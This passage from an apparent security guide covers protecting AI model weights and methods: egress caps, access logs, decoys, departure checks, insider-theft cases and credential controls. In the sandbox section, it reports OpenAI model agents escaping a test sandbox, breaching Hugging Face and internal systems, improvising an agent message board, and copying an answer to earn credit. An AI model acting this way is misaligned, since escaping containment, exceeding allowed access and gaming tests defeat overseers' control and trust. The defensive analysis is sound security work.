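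Ten people couldn't install output verification on their own, because it needs separate hardware and the cooperation of whoever runs the customer-facing servers. They could still try it on a research server, using the code that Rinberg and colleagues published. The check also finds bugs, which may interest the server's owner more than a hypothetical theft does.

### Getting a cap adopted

A simple cap on a research cluster is much easier to get. One network team usually controls the gateways, and hardly anyone notices a cap set well above normal use. A cap also doesn't require anyone to read a colleague's data. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* makes this distinction for a related technique, noting that limits on communication require only the amount and rate of data, while network taps typically collect the content as well.

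Most of the work comes before the cap is switched on. The team first has to measure outgoing traffic for perhaps a month, without blocking anything, and find out what each large transfer is for. Say the cluster normally sends 2 megabits per second, but a nightly job sends 18 gigabytes of results in an hour, which requires 40 megabits per second. A cap of 60 would leave room for everyone's work, and stealing a terabyte would take 37 hours. If the job's owner agrees to spread the transfer over eight hours, it needs only 5 megabits per second. The team can then lower the cap to 10, and the same theft would take more than nine days.

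Three things can go wrong even with a willing network team. The boundary may leave out a machine that holds a copy of the weights, or a connection that someone adds later. Somebody may raise the cap for a product launch and forget to lower it. Alarms may also go unanswered, so the security team has to agree before the cap goes live that someone will respond to them. A group that can't get weekend cover should ask for a lower cap instead.

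A software cap also depends on whoever administers the gateway. Greenblatt recommends cables that physically can't carry more than a set rate, with several independent devices to measure how much data leaves. RAND doesn't require limits built into hardware until SL4, and Rinberg and colleagues see output verification as part of the move from SL3 to SL4. A software cap on one cluster is well short of these measures, but it slows down a criminal group or an employee trying to send the files out over the network.

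### What a cap does not stop

- **Physical removal.** A drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket. One commenter on *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* praised the idea because it can slow a theft until the thief has to resort to a physical attack, which is harder but still possible. A company with a strict cap therefore has more reason to control who can enter its server rooms and what they carry out.
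- **Use of the model where it is.** Greenblatt notes that an attacker inside the data centre could leave the weights alone and run the model on the company's own machines. He thinks this is probably much less harmful than a theft, though it could still cause huge problems.
- **Theft at a partner's site.** The cap covers only the company's own boundary. Anthropic also offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It requires partners to have equivalent security, and the examples it gives include audit logs and approval for access but not egress limits.
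- **Slow theft that nobody looks for.** Under a cap of 10 megabits per second, a thief who uses only 1 may never set off the alarm, and will have a terabyte in 93 days. The gateway's records would show about 320 extra gigabytes a month, so someone has to add up the monthly totals for each destination and ask about any increase.

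## Logs, decoys and departures: noticing an insider

An employee who is on the access list, gets a request approved and stays below the egress limit has passed every barrier described so far. The company can then only notice what the employee is doing, which requires a record of how staff use the weights and someone to read it. Most companies already keep some logs, so a small group mainly needs to fill the gaps in them and find someone to read them.

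### What the record should hold

| Entry | Example | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| Who | An engineer's own account, plus any automated account she used | Who was responsible when several people share an automated account |
| Which copy | One training snapshot on the research cluster | Whether it belongs to a project she works on |
| How much | 1.9 terabytes | Whether she read one part of the model or all of it |
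| From which device | A server in the cluster, or a laptop | Whether the files went somewhere they never should |
| When | Sunday, 2.10 a.m. | Whether it fits with her other logins that day |
| For what reason | The approved request and its stated task | Whether she did what she asked to do |

Someone reading the access logs can learn much more from knowing both how much data was read and which device read it than from knowing either alone. A server reads all of a model's files when it starts the model, so a full read is normal on a machine that runs the model but alarming on a laptop.

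The people who run a system can usually delete its log entries. Each machine should therefore send its entries, as they happen, to a separate store that different people run. The store should accept new entries but let nobody change or delete them before a set date, which common cloud storage services offer as a setting. Numbering the entries makes a missing one visible. The store should also raise an alarm when a machine stops sending entries, because a thief who can't edit the log may still be able to switch off the program that writes it.

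All this needs the consent of the system's owner and the security team, and hardly anyone else will notice it. But if nobody reads the logs, however complete they are, they only help to reconstruct a theft that someone has discovered another way.

### The uploads that Google found nineteen months later

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI supercomputers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 until May 2023. He copied text from Google's documents into Apple Notes on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those, which prosecutors say helped him avoid immediate detection. They counted more than 1,000 files, or about three a day. If each was a megabyte, they could all be uploaded in under 15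 minutes over a connection capped at 10 megabits per second.

Google logged employees' file transfers, including those to outside storage services, and software and analysts regularly examined its security data. Even so, nobody seems to have noticed Ding's earlier uploads at the time. On 2 December 2023, while he was in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google detected this within days. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave Google. He also signed a statement that he had deleted everything.

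Ding resigned on 26 December. About three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It suspended his access and searched his network history only after learning this, and then found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. In camera footage from the entrance to his building, its investigators also saw another employee scanning Ding's badge on three days when he was in China.

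The search used records that Google already held, so the easiest improvement would have been to run it on 8 December, when the company had caught Ding uploading files and had only his word that there were no others. A search that day could not have brought the files back, since they had been in his account for at least seven months, but it would have come before he downloaded them to his own computer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* describes trial evidence that he did so less than two weeks before he resigned, which puts the download after the interview.

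A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reported. He wrote that there had been "no indication at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China" had ties to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stand. At sentencing, Chhabria described a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quoted him, and gave Ding a day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, MLex reported in October.

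The stolen secrets concerned Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of chips, not model weights. Ding's lawyers argued that a wide range of Google's employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Prosecutors had alleged that only staff whose jobs related to the subject could open them, and the jury rejected the defence. A company that does give all its staff access to such documents may find it harder to persuade a court that they contain trade secrets.

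### Twenty false alarms

Nobody can read every line of a log, so companies use software that flags unusual behaviour. Even software that rarely flags innocent people can flag far more of them than thieves. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and the software flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones, or about 20 people. If it also flags the thief, an investigator who picks one of the 21 names at random has about a 5 per cent chance of picking the thief.

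In general, if the detector catches a thief with probability d and flags an innocent person with probability f, then

share of alarms that are real ≈ d ÷ (d + f × number of innocent people)

A company can't do much about the number of thieves, and lowering f is difficult because honest people do odd things, such as changing projects, working through the night before a deadline and downloading a lot of material at once. It can much more easily reduce the number of people it examines. The table assumes that the thief is among the people examined and that the detector always catches thieves.

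| People examined | Innocent people flagged at each check | Real share of alarms | False alarms in a year of weekly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 5% | About 1,040 |
| 200 | 2 | 33% | About 100 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 67% | About 25 |

Cutting the access list to 50 people therefore makes the same detector far more useful. If each alarm takes an hour to check, alarms from 2,000 people would take up more than half of an analyst's working year, while alarms from 50 would take about half an hour a week. In most years there will be no thief, so every alarm will be false.

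Requiring two signals before raising an alarm also reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if the signals were independent. If large downloads and late logins each flagged 1 per cent of innocent people independently, requiring both would flag one in 10,000. The actual rate would be higher, because an engineer with a deadline the next day is likely to do both.

### Files that nobody should open

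A decoy is a file or credential with no legitimate use, so almost nobody has an innocent reason to touch it. A group might put a folder that looks like an old model snapshot in a storage system where thieves would search, or add a fake password to a configuration file and set up an alert for any attempt to use it. The decoy needs a believable name and location but hardly any storage, because a file can be listed as a terabyte while taking up very little disk space.

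Suppose a decoy attracts only 30 per cent of thieves, and one honest employee finds it by accident each year. In a year with one thief, the formula gives only a 23 per cent chance that an alarm is real, but the security team has one false alarm to deal with instead of 1,040, and a short conversation will probably settle it.

Decoys work best against someone who is looking around, such as an outsider with a stolen login who doesn't know where the company keeps its models. An insider often has no need to look around. Ding copied material from his own field of work, so Google would have learned nothing about him from a fake snapshot elsewhere on the network. For monitoring the few people who handle real weights every day, the access log is much more useful than a decoy.

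Software causes most accidental alarms from decoy files. Backup programs, virus scanners and search tools open every file they can find, and an AI agent that searches a file system for its user may do the same. The team can exclude the backup account from the alarm, but then a thief who takes over that account can open the decoy unnoticed. A fake password avoids much of this problem, since a scanner may read a password but wouldn't normally try it.

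As with a scan, the system's owner and the security team have to agree to a decoy beforehand and know where it is. Other employees should know that the company uses decoys but not where they are. Dull names are best, because a folder called "executive salaries" will attract curious employees as well as dishonest ones. Someone should also set off each decoy every few months to check that the alarm still reaches a person, since the engineer who installed it may have changed jobs.

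### When someone resigns

Shortly before people leave a company, they have access to its secrets and a new use for them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT division, who have collected insider cases from many industries, found that employees who steal intellectual property often do it within about a month of leaving. They recommended looking more closely at what departing staff did in that period.

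A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI fits this pattern. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential information about its Grok models to personal storage days before he resigned, after accepting a job at OpenAI. According to the complaint, xAI discovered the copying about two weeks after the resignation, when staff reviewed logs from its security software. xAI also accused Li of deleting logs and his browser history. Keeping logs where the people they cover can't edit them guards against this. xAI described the material as trade secrets and doesn't seem to have claimed that he took Grok's weights.

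If xAI's account is right, removing Li's access on the day he resigned would have been too late. Reviewing his recent transfers that day, instead of two weeks later, would have taken little effort and might have helped, because he was still an employee and the company could more easily have asked for its files back.

A departure procedure for people with access to weights might run as follows:

1. The personnel department tells the security team about a resignation on the day it arrives.
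2. The system's owner ends the person's access to the weights, closes open sessions and changes any shared passwords they knew.
3. A member of the security team reads the person's access log and list of large transfers.
4. The person keeps the documents and tools needed to hand over their work.
5. On the last day, the company collects its devices and closes the remaining accounts.

The third step can be short. If 15 per cent of 50 people leave each year, the security team has seven or eight logs to read, which takes about 15 hours a year at two hours each. The team should read further back than CERT's findings suggest. Ding's main series of uploads began 19 months before he resigned and ended almost eight months before, so a review of his last 30 or even 90 days would have missed it. A log of access to weights is small enough to keep for several years.

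A researcher who loses access to the weights on giving two weeks' notice can't finish an experiment that needs them, or show a successor how to run it. With seven or eight departures a year, that adds up to about 15 weeks of restricted work. If the company locked people out of everything as soon as they resigned, employees would learn to announce their plans at the last moment, and the few dishonest ones would copy what they wanted first. Limiting the immediate cut to the weights and other highly sensitive systems avoids most of these problems. The cut should apply to everyone who leaves.

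A small group can't make the personnel department do anything, but it can ask for an automatic message to the security team whenever someone leaves. Where access already expires after a day or a week, the person's access will end largely on its own even if the message isn't sent.

Speed matters more when a suspect may leave the country. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home the day before. In an older case, a former Twitter employee accused of helping Saudi officials left the United States before prosecutors could charge him, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

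### A recorder behind the television

Computer logs don't cover the conversations in which executives discuss the same secrets. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recording device, hidden in folded toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. It was a commercial circuit board with a microphone that sells for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said its staff used AI to identify the person who had planted it. By early October the room had a camera, which recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, apparently checking behind the television. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October.

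Prosecutors charged Alfozan with illegally intercepting conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the charge. They allege that he used a chatbot account in his wife's name to learn how to build a recorder that would react to speech and encrypt its memory card, and that he installed the device on 28 September. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that investigators also found photographs on his phone of at least one other hidden recorder.

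OpenAI got no files from the card, but prosecutors said in a 23 November court filing they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's own computer. Dozens came from meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). If so, somebody was recording well before 28 September, perhaps with another device. Prosecutors also reported a photograph of what appears to be a confidential term sheet for a partnership with another company.

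The allegations about Saudi Arabia go beyond the charge. Prosecutors say Alfozan, a Saudi national, was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI project there. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government, and Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for it. Prosecutors did not accuse him of spying in the original complaint, and they wrote that he may have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

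OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. The filing that followed in November concerns recordings and a document, and does not allege a theft of weights either. None of the three cases appears to involve the weights of a frontier model. They are evidence of how insiders behave and how companies find them, but not of how often anyone tries to steal weights or how well a log of weight access would work against someone who tried.

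Only executives and their assistants could book the room, and prosecutors say that Alfozan had no authority to enter it. But the booking rule didn't physically keep anyone out, and there was no camera inside when the device was planted. An inexpensive badge reader might have made the recording harder by keeping unauthorised staff out, or at least logging who opened the door. So might regular checks behind the furniture in a few sensitive rooms, which cost even less.

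The second measure is to hide executives' travel plans and meeting places from the AI tool that OpenAI's employees use to search internal information, unless the person asking needs them. Prosecutors say that Alfozan asked the tool where the leadership met. According to the Reuters report on NDTV, he also used it to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. An alarm for such questions would run into the base-rate problem, because plenty of honest employees ask where a meeting is. Hiding the information would be simpler. The owner of the calendar system could probably do it, and nobody would have to judge a colleague's motives.

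### What insider programmes achieve

Companies with more resources combine logs, departure checks, training and investigations into an insider-risk programme. It's hard to say how many thefts these programmes prevent. CERT's cases come from discovered thefts, so they may leave out clever insiders. A company also can't observe the thefts its programme discouraged. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without a programme, and companies have little reason to publish the data this requires. The auditors who examined the National Security Agency's reforms after Snowden mostly checked whether the agency had carried out its measures, rather than whether they worked.

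The cases give better evidence for individual steps. Google found the main copying by examining existing records, and xAI says it did too. OpenAI found a physical object and then worked out who had put it there. In each case, the copying or recording had probably been going on for days or months before the company identified someone. A small group would be wise to promise its colleagues a faster, better-documented investigation and some deterrence, but not that the company will stop an insider in time.

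### Monitoring can also find the people who complain

Many employees will object to all this, with good reason. If the detector from the example runs every week, an honest employee has a 41 per cent chance of being flagged at least once a year (1 − 0.99^52, if the checks are independent). In practice it would keep flagging the same people, because they travel, work odd hours or have relatives abroad. Alfozan's lawyer asked the public not to make assumptions based on his client's nationality. A company that treats foreign nationality as a warning sign would flag many innocent staff and offend them, including people whose help it needs to notice a real thief.

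Executives could also use the records against people who report wrongdoing. A log that shows who copied a secret document also shows who read a safety report the week before a journalist wrote about it. After OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers, employees who are worried about safety will ask what the next internal review could search. If Shlegeris's ten build the logging system, an indifferent company that becomes irritated with them might use it to get rid of them.

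This objection is very strong against reading messages but only fairly weak against logging access to weights. An employee who wants to warn a regulator needs emails, test results or meeting minutes, and has no use for two terabytes of weights. A small group can therefore propose a log of access to the weight files that excludes messages, documents and contacts with outsiders.

The narrow version would have missed Ding, who took documents, and probably Li as well. One compromise is to count files and bytes that go to personal storage accounts without recording what is in them. A steady stream of PDF files to a private account would then stand out. The count could also expose an employee who was collecting evidence of misconduct, so anyone who investigates it needs rules:

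- **Published scope.** Staff can read what the company records, for how long and who may look at it. Any extension needs advance notice and a stated reason.
- **Outside review.** Nobody searches a named person's records at the request of that person's manager alone. A second reviewer from outside the line of management, perhaps in the legal department, has to approve the search.
- **A log of the searches.** The system records who looked at whose records and why. Staff see the totals once a year.
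- **Protected reports.** A complaint about safety is never grounds for a search, and the company doesn't monitor the channels it provides for such complaints.

These safeguards work only if the people in charge respect them. The legal department works for the company, and executives who want to find a whistleblower can usually get an exception. The group can make that harder by asking the owner to have the log system block any search that lacks the second approval, but administrators may get around this as they do other approvals. Narrow scope is the most dependable protection, because executives can't search records the company never collected.

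The same reasoning applies to how long the company keeps records. The Ding case is a good reason to keep the log of weight access for at least two years. Transfer counts reveal more about people's private habits, so the company could delete them after a year unless an investigation is open. By December 2023, that rule would have erased the counts for the first six months of Ding's uploads and kept the rest.

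## Protecting the code, credentials and test environments around training

A training run constantly reads and writes the weights, so someone who controls the run can copy them without requesting access. They can gain that control through the training code, the passwords and keys that the cluster's machines use to log in to one another, or the build system, which turns source code into the programs the machines run. For example, an intruder who can change the training code can make the run copy a snapshot of the weights to a less protected folder. The access log would record only an automated account reading the files it reads every day.

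The intruder could also change the next model instead of the current one. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that AI models increasingly shape and monitor the development of their successors, and a model could fudge numbers or hide inconvenient results in ways that are very hard to catch. A person with the right access could do the same.

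### Five inexpensive measures

A small group can propose each of these measures for one system at a time.

| Measure | What it costs | Who must consent | What it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and signed code | Some days to set up, then minutes per change | The owners of the code and of the cluster | One stolen account, or one dishonest engineer, changing the training code | The reviewer misses a subtle change, or someone takes over the build system |
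| Short-lived credentials | Engineers have to rewrite old scripts | The owner of each system | Use of an old password or key that leaked | A thief inside the network uses a fresh one |
| Hardware security keys | Tens of dollars per key, plus replacing lost ones | Whoever runs the login system | Theft of passwords through fake login pages | A thief takes over a session that is already open |
| Approved software only | Someone has to answer requests for new programs | The machine's owner and its users | Malicious programs and browser add-ons | An approved program has a flaw, or can run any script |
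| Regular review of internal tools | Perhaps a few days of work per tool | The tool's owner | Weaknesses that staff introduce by accident | Somebody changes the tool the next day |

The training cluster can be set up to run only programs built from code that a second person has reviewed, as Google's servers do. The build system adds a cryptographic signature to each program, and nobody else can create that signature. Researchers wouldn't accept this for every experiment, since they may change their code many times a day. The rule can instead cover only the automated account that trains the main model, while experiments run under other accounts that can't open the main model's snapshots. The settings and data for a training run need the same protection as the code, because changing them can alter a model just as much. Whoever controls the build system can sign anything, so its access list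 should be one of the shortest in the company.

**Short-lived credentials.** Programs log in with secrets too, and engineers often paste these into code by mistake. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat an earlier RAND figure that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, a service that stores source code, contain an unprotected secret. Suppose a company's engineers make 10,000 changes a month and leak secrets at the same rate, or 55 a month. If each secret is new when it leaks, then

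leaked secrets that still work = leaks per month × lifetime in months

| Lifetime of a secret | Leaked secrets that work at any moment |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 660 |
| 90 days | 165 |
| 1 day | 1.8 |
| 1 hour | 0.08 |

If credentials expire after an hour, a thief who searches the code will usually find none that work. But a thief who is already inside and can watch for new credentials needs only minutes. An hour is also long enough to send 450 gigabytes over an uncapped connection of 1 gigabit per second, so expiry works best together with an egress limit. The main drawback is that old scripts stop working when their permanent passwords are removed. The group can avoid most complaints by starting with the credentials that give access to weight storage.

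**Hardware security keys.** Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that slightly more advanced tricks can beat the most common kinds of multifactor login. For example, a thief can persuade someone to type a code sent to their phone into a fake page, then use the code to log in. A hardware key checks the site's address before it responds, so a fake page gets nothing useful. Two keys each for the 50 people on a shortened access list would cost a few thousand dollars, which a team's own budget may cover. The help desk is often the weak spot, because a thief who convinces its staff that the key is lost may get in without one.

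Allowing only approved software to run suits build servers, the machines that issue credentials, and administrators' laptops, which need few programs. It would fail within days on researchers' ordinary machines, because researchers constantly install new packages. The approved list should name exact versions, since an attacker may tamper with an update to a trusted program. It should also leave out general script interpreters such as Python where possible, because a machine that can run any script can in effect run any program.

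**Regular review of internal tools.** Someone has to check what a tool can access, who can change it, and whether it still has the limits its designers intended. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), OpenAI uses AI models to search its systems for excessive permissions, configuration errors and unintended connections. A small group could start by reviewing one tool this way, with its owner's permission. A review every six months isn't enough by itself if researchers modify the tool every week, so changes to its permissions or network connections should trigger a new one.

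### OpenAI's shared repository

Five people told Reuters that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, known as a monorepo. According to NDTV's version of the Reuters report, anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly.

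OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo doesn't contain all of its code, the critical details of its models, or the weights. If so, someone who copied the whole repository would not have a working model. But keeping the weights elsewhere protects them only if unreviewed code from the monorepo can't run on machines that can read them. OpenAI's reply, as Reuters reports it, doesn't settle whether such code can run there, which is the first thing a worried employee should ask about a shared repository.

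In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security firm, reached OpenAI's monorepo from outside the company. They found a flaw in OpenAI's public community forum and a weakness in the login system that the forum shared with other OpenAI services, which let them take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One of those accounts had a coding agent connected to OpenAI's code (Plumb, 2026, *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*). The researchers used the connection to propose a single harmless change to the monorepo and then stopped, without reading the source code or testing how much further they could go. The process took less than 72 hours.

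OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after Hacktron reported it. Other independent researchers told Frenkel and colleagues that the company had initially disregarded their reports of serious bugs. Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on AI models and received a $6,500 reward, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced higher rewards, with up to $172,000 for exceptional findings, according to its statement in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

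If Hacktron had been hostile, required reviews would have limited the damage, because somebody else would have had to approve its changes before they took effect, but they would not have stopped it from reading the code. Plumb explains that GitHub's permissions apply to a whole repository, so a company can't hide one folder of a monorepo from an account that may read the rest. To keep most employees from reading a sensitive project, the company has to move it to its own repository. The project's lead can usually propose this, but the move requires help from the people who run the build system, and engineers elsewhere can no longer search all the code at once. Hardware keys probably wouldn't have helped, because the researchers took over accounts of people who had already logged in.

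### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems. According to Inc. Russia, which draws on the Washington Post, Cathedral's researchers spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then used AI agents to attack the outside business programs that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. In under 12 hours of work, the agents found a way to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about the company's most advanced models.

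Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that, according to Anthropic, the data involved included contact details and basic account records of certain customers and partners, but no source code or weights. Anthropic also said that Cathedral hadn't reached customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral's report, and the company cut off access the same day. It kept the affected services off until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

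The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and broke the rules of Anthropic's reward programme by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Both have reasons to slant their accounts, since Cathedral sells security services and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the head of security at Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post and thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better. His view deserves some weight because he wasn't party to the dispute, though he works for another AI company. We can't tell from Anthropic's list of customer data how much Cathedral learned about Anthropic's own models from Slack.

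Infobae argues that AI laboratories guard their models closely but run payroll and meetings on ordinary business software. Its claim that the model defenses stopped the Hacktron and Cathedral intrusions and the recorder at OpenAI goes too far. Hacktron stopped voluntarily, and prosecutors don't allege that the man accused of planting the recorder tried to reach the weights, so neither case tested those defenses. The Cathedral case is slightly better evidence, because Anthropic's own software apparently withstood the intrusion for a few days.

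Ordinary office software matters to the security of the weights because a chat message may contain a password and a staff list shows an attacker whom to deceive. The IT department can extend the access inventory from people to programs by listing every outside program connected to Slack or the company's documents, disconnecting those that nobody uses, and reducing what the others can read. Employees can take some steps without anyone's consent, such as switching off automatic transcription when they host a sensitive meeting and no longer posting credentials in their team's chat.

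### When a test environment failed

A sandbox is a closed environment in which researchers can test a model without letting it affect anything else. According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI employees modified internal tools, including its sandboxes, without regular security reviews. The Hugging Face incident in July began in a sandbox, though Reuters doesn't claim that the lack of reviews caused it.

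OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models' agents got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosted the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report, reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets and eventually gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. Axios mentions no theft of OpenAI's weights, but the earlier measures are supposed to keep this kind of access from anyone who might misuse it.

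OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble beforehand. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on duty decided that the test didn't need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents go on the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Better alarms alone would not have helped much, because the people who received them had to weigh a vague risk against the certain delay of interrupting a test. A rule written in advance makes that decision easier: if a model reaches something outside its sandbox, the test stops until someone who doesn't work on it has found out why. The test's owner has to agree to the rule, and an executive in a hurry could overrule it.

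Outside experts blamed inadequate isolation. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos said that such a test belongs in an environment with no internet connection. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought OpenAI had perhaps been "a little sloppy". He also suggested using language models to review the logs, which are too long for a person to read.

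OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its frontier models without live internet access and has put three layers around them. The sandbox restricts what a model may do, a virtual machine separates the work from the underlying computer, and an outer boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape. This is far beyond what ten people could arrange. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the company also moved engineers to security, paused some work on frontier models and slowed its testing. Its new monitoring is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour.

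A small group can still ask the owner of one test environment for a few things:

- Remove every real credential from it, and use dummy accounts that open nothing else.
- Keep it off any machine that also stores weights or runs ordinary company services.
- Allow connections only to named destinations, or to none if the test doesn't need them.
- Try to get out of it before each major test, with the security team's permission.

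The owner has a reason to agree apart from theft, because even a researcher with no interest in security wants to know whether a model solved a problem or found an existing answer. OpenAI found that one agent had exploited a weakness to reach a program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer, and received credit for success. Such credit teaches a model to look for more weaknesses during training, and makes the score meaningless in a test.

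### How AI agents should hold access

Companies now let agents do a large share of their programming, and the easiest way to set one up is to let it use an employee's login. The agent can then reach everything the employee can, at any hour, and its actions are hard to tell apart from the employee's in the logs. Hacktron got from an employee's account to OpenAI's code in roughly this way.

Erik Avakian, a former head of information security for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that companies should start "with the credential" and not with the agent. They should find out which login each agent uses, what it can read and change, and which other systems it can reach from there. If nobody can answer quickly, he considers that the first problem to fix. Avakian recommends giving agents separate identities, narrow permissions and short-lived credentials. In practice, an agent that repairs failing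 tests in one repository might get access like this:

1. It has its own account, so that the logs show which actions were the agent's.
2. It may read and propose changes to that one repository, and can't reach weight storage, chat or the company's password store.
3. Its credential expires after an hour, which GitHub already offers for connected programs.
4. A named engineer answers for it, renews its permissions every few months and shuts it down when the work ends. If she leaves, someone else takes it over or it stops.

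A team can do all this for its own agents if the code platform allows it. The extra accounts take some work to manage, and an agent may stop halfway through a long task when its credential expires. Companies usually prevent these interruptions by letting the agent request a new credential automatically. A thief who controls the agent can do the same, so limiting what each credential permits matters more than making it expire quickly.

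Agents also complicate the rule that a second person must approve a change. If an engineer approves code that she asked an agent to write, or her own agent approves code that she wrote, only one person has been involved. For the training code, the second approval should come from a person who controls neither the change nor the agent that wrote it.

Permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. If an agent that can read confidential files but has no internet connection can message an agent that has one, the two can send the files out. Agents at OpenAI improvised a message board in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI now tests whether agents it means to isolate from each other can communicate. Whoever reviews permissions should consider the combined access of all the agents that share a folder, a chat channel or a repository.

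### Training methods are harder to protect than weights

Even if a company secured all its code, its employees would still know how it trains its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include ways of preparing data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it more cheaply. Such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

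A thief who steals a better training method can use it for every later model, provided they have the computers, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights are a single model that will become outdated. The method is also much easier to move. At a cap of 1 megabit per second, ten pages of notes (about 30 kilobytes) take a quarter of a second to transfer, while a terabyte of weights takes 93 days.

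Methods are hard to protect because they are small and because many people need to know them to use them, whereas hardly anyone needs to read raw weights. Restricting access to a document also achieves little when colleagues remember what it said. Outsiders can sometimes work out a technique by watching how the finished model behaves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism, for example, which almost all current language models depend on, is compact enough to leak in a casual conversation.

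The researchers consulted 20 experts, mainly through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and identified 44 attack vectors. They took 38 from RAND's work on model weights and added six: surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from inside, reading over someone's shoulder, former employees, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, and poisoned training data that later makes a model leak information. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit leaked credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees, because those attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal too much at conferences.

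RAND's framework for insights has five levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker. They build on the levels for weights, but a company may aim higher for one than for the other. For example, it could protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. That seems a sensible order for a small group as well, since the first two levels cause little disruption and the experts largely agreed about them. From level 3 on, the measures include monitoring employees' behaviour and banning personal devices from research, and the experts disagreed about whether the benefits justify the cost. (The study takes no position on which insights a company should keep secret at all, because sharing some of them may do more good than harm.)

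| Measure from RAND's first two levels | Who can introduce it |
|---|---|
| Share unpublished methods only with the teams that need them | The research team's lead |
| Don't send sensitive methods through insecure channels | Each team, for its own messages |
| Keep secret keys out of code that runs on users' devices | The code's owner |
| Encrypt the disks of laptops that hold research notes | The IT department, or often the laptop's user |
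| Allow only approved browser add-ons | The IT department |
| Install software that detects intrusions on important machines | The security team, with money for licences |
| Control whether sensitive methods go into a model's training data | The owner of that training data |
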